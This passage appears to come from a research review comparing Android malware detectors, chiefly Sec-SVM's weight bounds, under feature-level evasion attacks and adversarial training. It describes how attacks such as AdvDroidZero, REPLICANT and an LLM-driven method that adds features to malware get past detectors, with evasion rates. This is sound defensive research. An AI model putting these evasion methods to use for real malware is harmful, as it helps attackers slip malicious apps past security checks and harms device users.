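Weight bounds should do best when attackers can make only a few changes. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network, ran a competition with such limits in 2025. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà won it, and their paper *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the rules and their winning detector.

Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and admitted only those that flagged at most 1% of the benign ones. In the track for attacks on feature vectors, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features. The attacker knew which features the detector used but not its weights, and could query its scores without limit.

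Sec-SVM and SVM-CB, which caps only the weights of unstable features, both met the 1% limit and took part. The winner, DeepTrust, passes each app through a sequence of neural networks trained in different ways, and a single network makes the final decision. Its detection rate under these attacks was up to 266% higher than the next-best entrant's. Since DeepTrust can't have caught more than 100% of the malware, the next-best entrant caught at most 27% where the gap was widest. Sec-SVM and SVM-CB can't have caught more than that once the attacker could change 100 features.

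*LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors* (Lan and Nait-Abdesselam, 2025) describes an attack that makes far fewer than a hundred changes per app. One language model adds a feature to the malware's list, and a second judges whether the result looks malicious. The most successful pair of models made about three attempts per app, adding at most one feature each time, and 97.1% of the malware evaded a standard linear SVM.

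Lan and Nait-Abdesselam didn't test Sec-SVM. With tight weight bounds, it might have detected many of these apps, because only three features were added. The language models get no feedback from the real detector, so they wouldn't have added more features if an app was still detected. An attacker who could query the detector would have them add more.

### Why the studies disagree about Sec-SVM

In 2017, Sec-SVM forced a perfect-knowledge attacker to make 7.5 times as many changes as the standard SVM did. In most of the 2026 results, the two detectors are about equally easy to evade. These findings are compatible because the 2017 study counted changes at a fixed detection rate, while the newer studies count successes when the attacker can make hundreds of changes. If 300 changes are allowed, an attacker who needs fifteen succeeds just as surely as one who needs two.

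The results for AdvDroidZero are harder to reconcile. Its success rate against Sec-SVM was 20 percentage points lower than against the standard SVM in McFadden and colleagues' tests, but five points higher in Scano and colleagues' tests on 2018 apps. The number of queries doesn't explain the difference, since Sec-SVM was also no harder to evade after 10 or 20 queries in Scano and colleagues' tests. The difference may arise partly because McFadden and colleagues gave AdvDroidZero only the substitute's scores, which may be a poorer guide to Sec-SVM than to the standard SVM.

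The bounds may also have differed in strength. Scano and colleagues don't report theirs, but the losses in detection give some indication of how strong they were. Their Sec-SVM with all features lost only 2.2 points of detection on the 2018 apps and was no harder to evade by query. Their version with 10,000 features lost nine points, and evading it took about six times as many changes as evading the standard SVM when the attacker knew the weights. Bounds that reduce detection very little may be too loose to hinder an attacker. Confirming this would require varying the bounds while keeping the features and the attack the same.

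Differences in false positive rates probably don't explain Sec-SVM's poor recent results. If nine tenths of Scano and colleagues' 2018 test apps were benign, their detectors using all features flagged about 3.6% of the benign apps. Lowering that rate to the 1% used in 2017 would require a higher threshold, which would be closer to the malware's scores and make evasion easier.

AdvDroidZero's success rate against Sec-SVM also fell, from 89% on the 2018 apps to 33% on the newer ones. The rate against the standard SVM fell by a similar amount, from 84% to 31%, so the drop can't be credited to Sec-SVM's bounds. The small edits worked about as well in both periods, so the detectors were still vulnerable on the newer malware.

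### Bounds combined with adversarial training

A defender can combine weight bounds with adversarial training, the kind of retraining on evasive samples that Li and Vorobeychik used. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds with each of two attacks, the transplantation attack and a version of REPLICANT with access to the detector's scores. They then attacked the retrained detectors with that version of REPLICANT.

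| Attack used in training | Evasion, standard SVM | Evasion, Sec-SVM | First-month F1, standard SVM | First-month F1, Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation | 99.9% | 48.4% | 80.7% | 68.3% |
| REPLICANT | 9.8% | 8.9% | 73.7% | 60.8% |

Retraining on transplants did not reduce the standard SVM's evasion rate but halved Sec-SVM's. The attack always picks the pieces that lower the score most, so its examples use only a few of the available pieces. The standard SVM can learn to discount those pieces and still have large negative weights on others. Sec-SVM's bounds rule out such weights, which may be why it benefited more from the same examples.

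Retraining on REPLICANT's more varied examples made both detectors much harder to evade, and the bounds on Sec-SVM's weights made almost no further difference. Retraining also lowered Sec-SVM's first-month F1 by 18 points, from 78.7% to 60.8%, compared with eight points for the standard SVM. Over the longer test period, however, it raised Sec-SVM's average F1 from 24.7% to 32.2% and left the standard SVM's roughly unchanged.

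This robustness holds only against edits like those in the training data. McFadden and colleagues also retrained all seven detectors on attacks that used half the pieces of code and then let the attacker use the other half. REPLICANT's average evasion rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.
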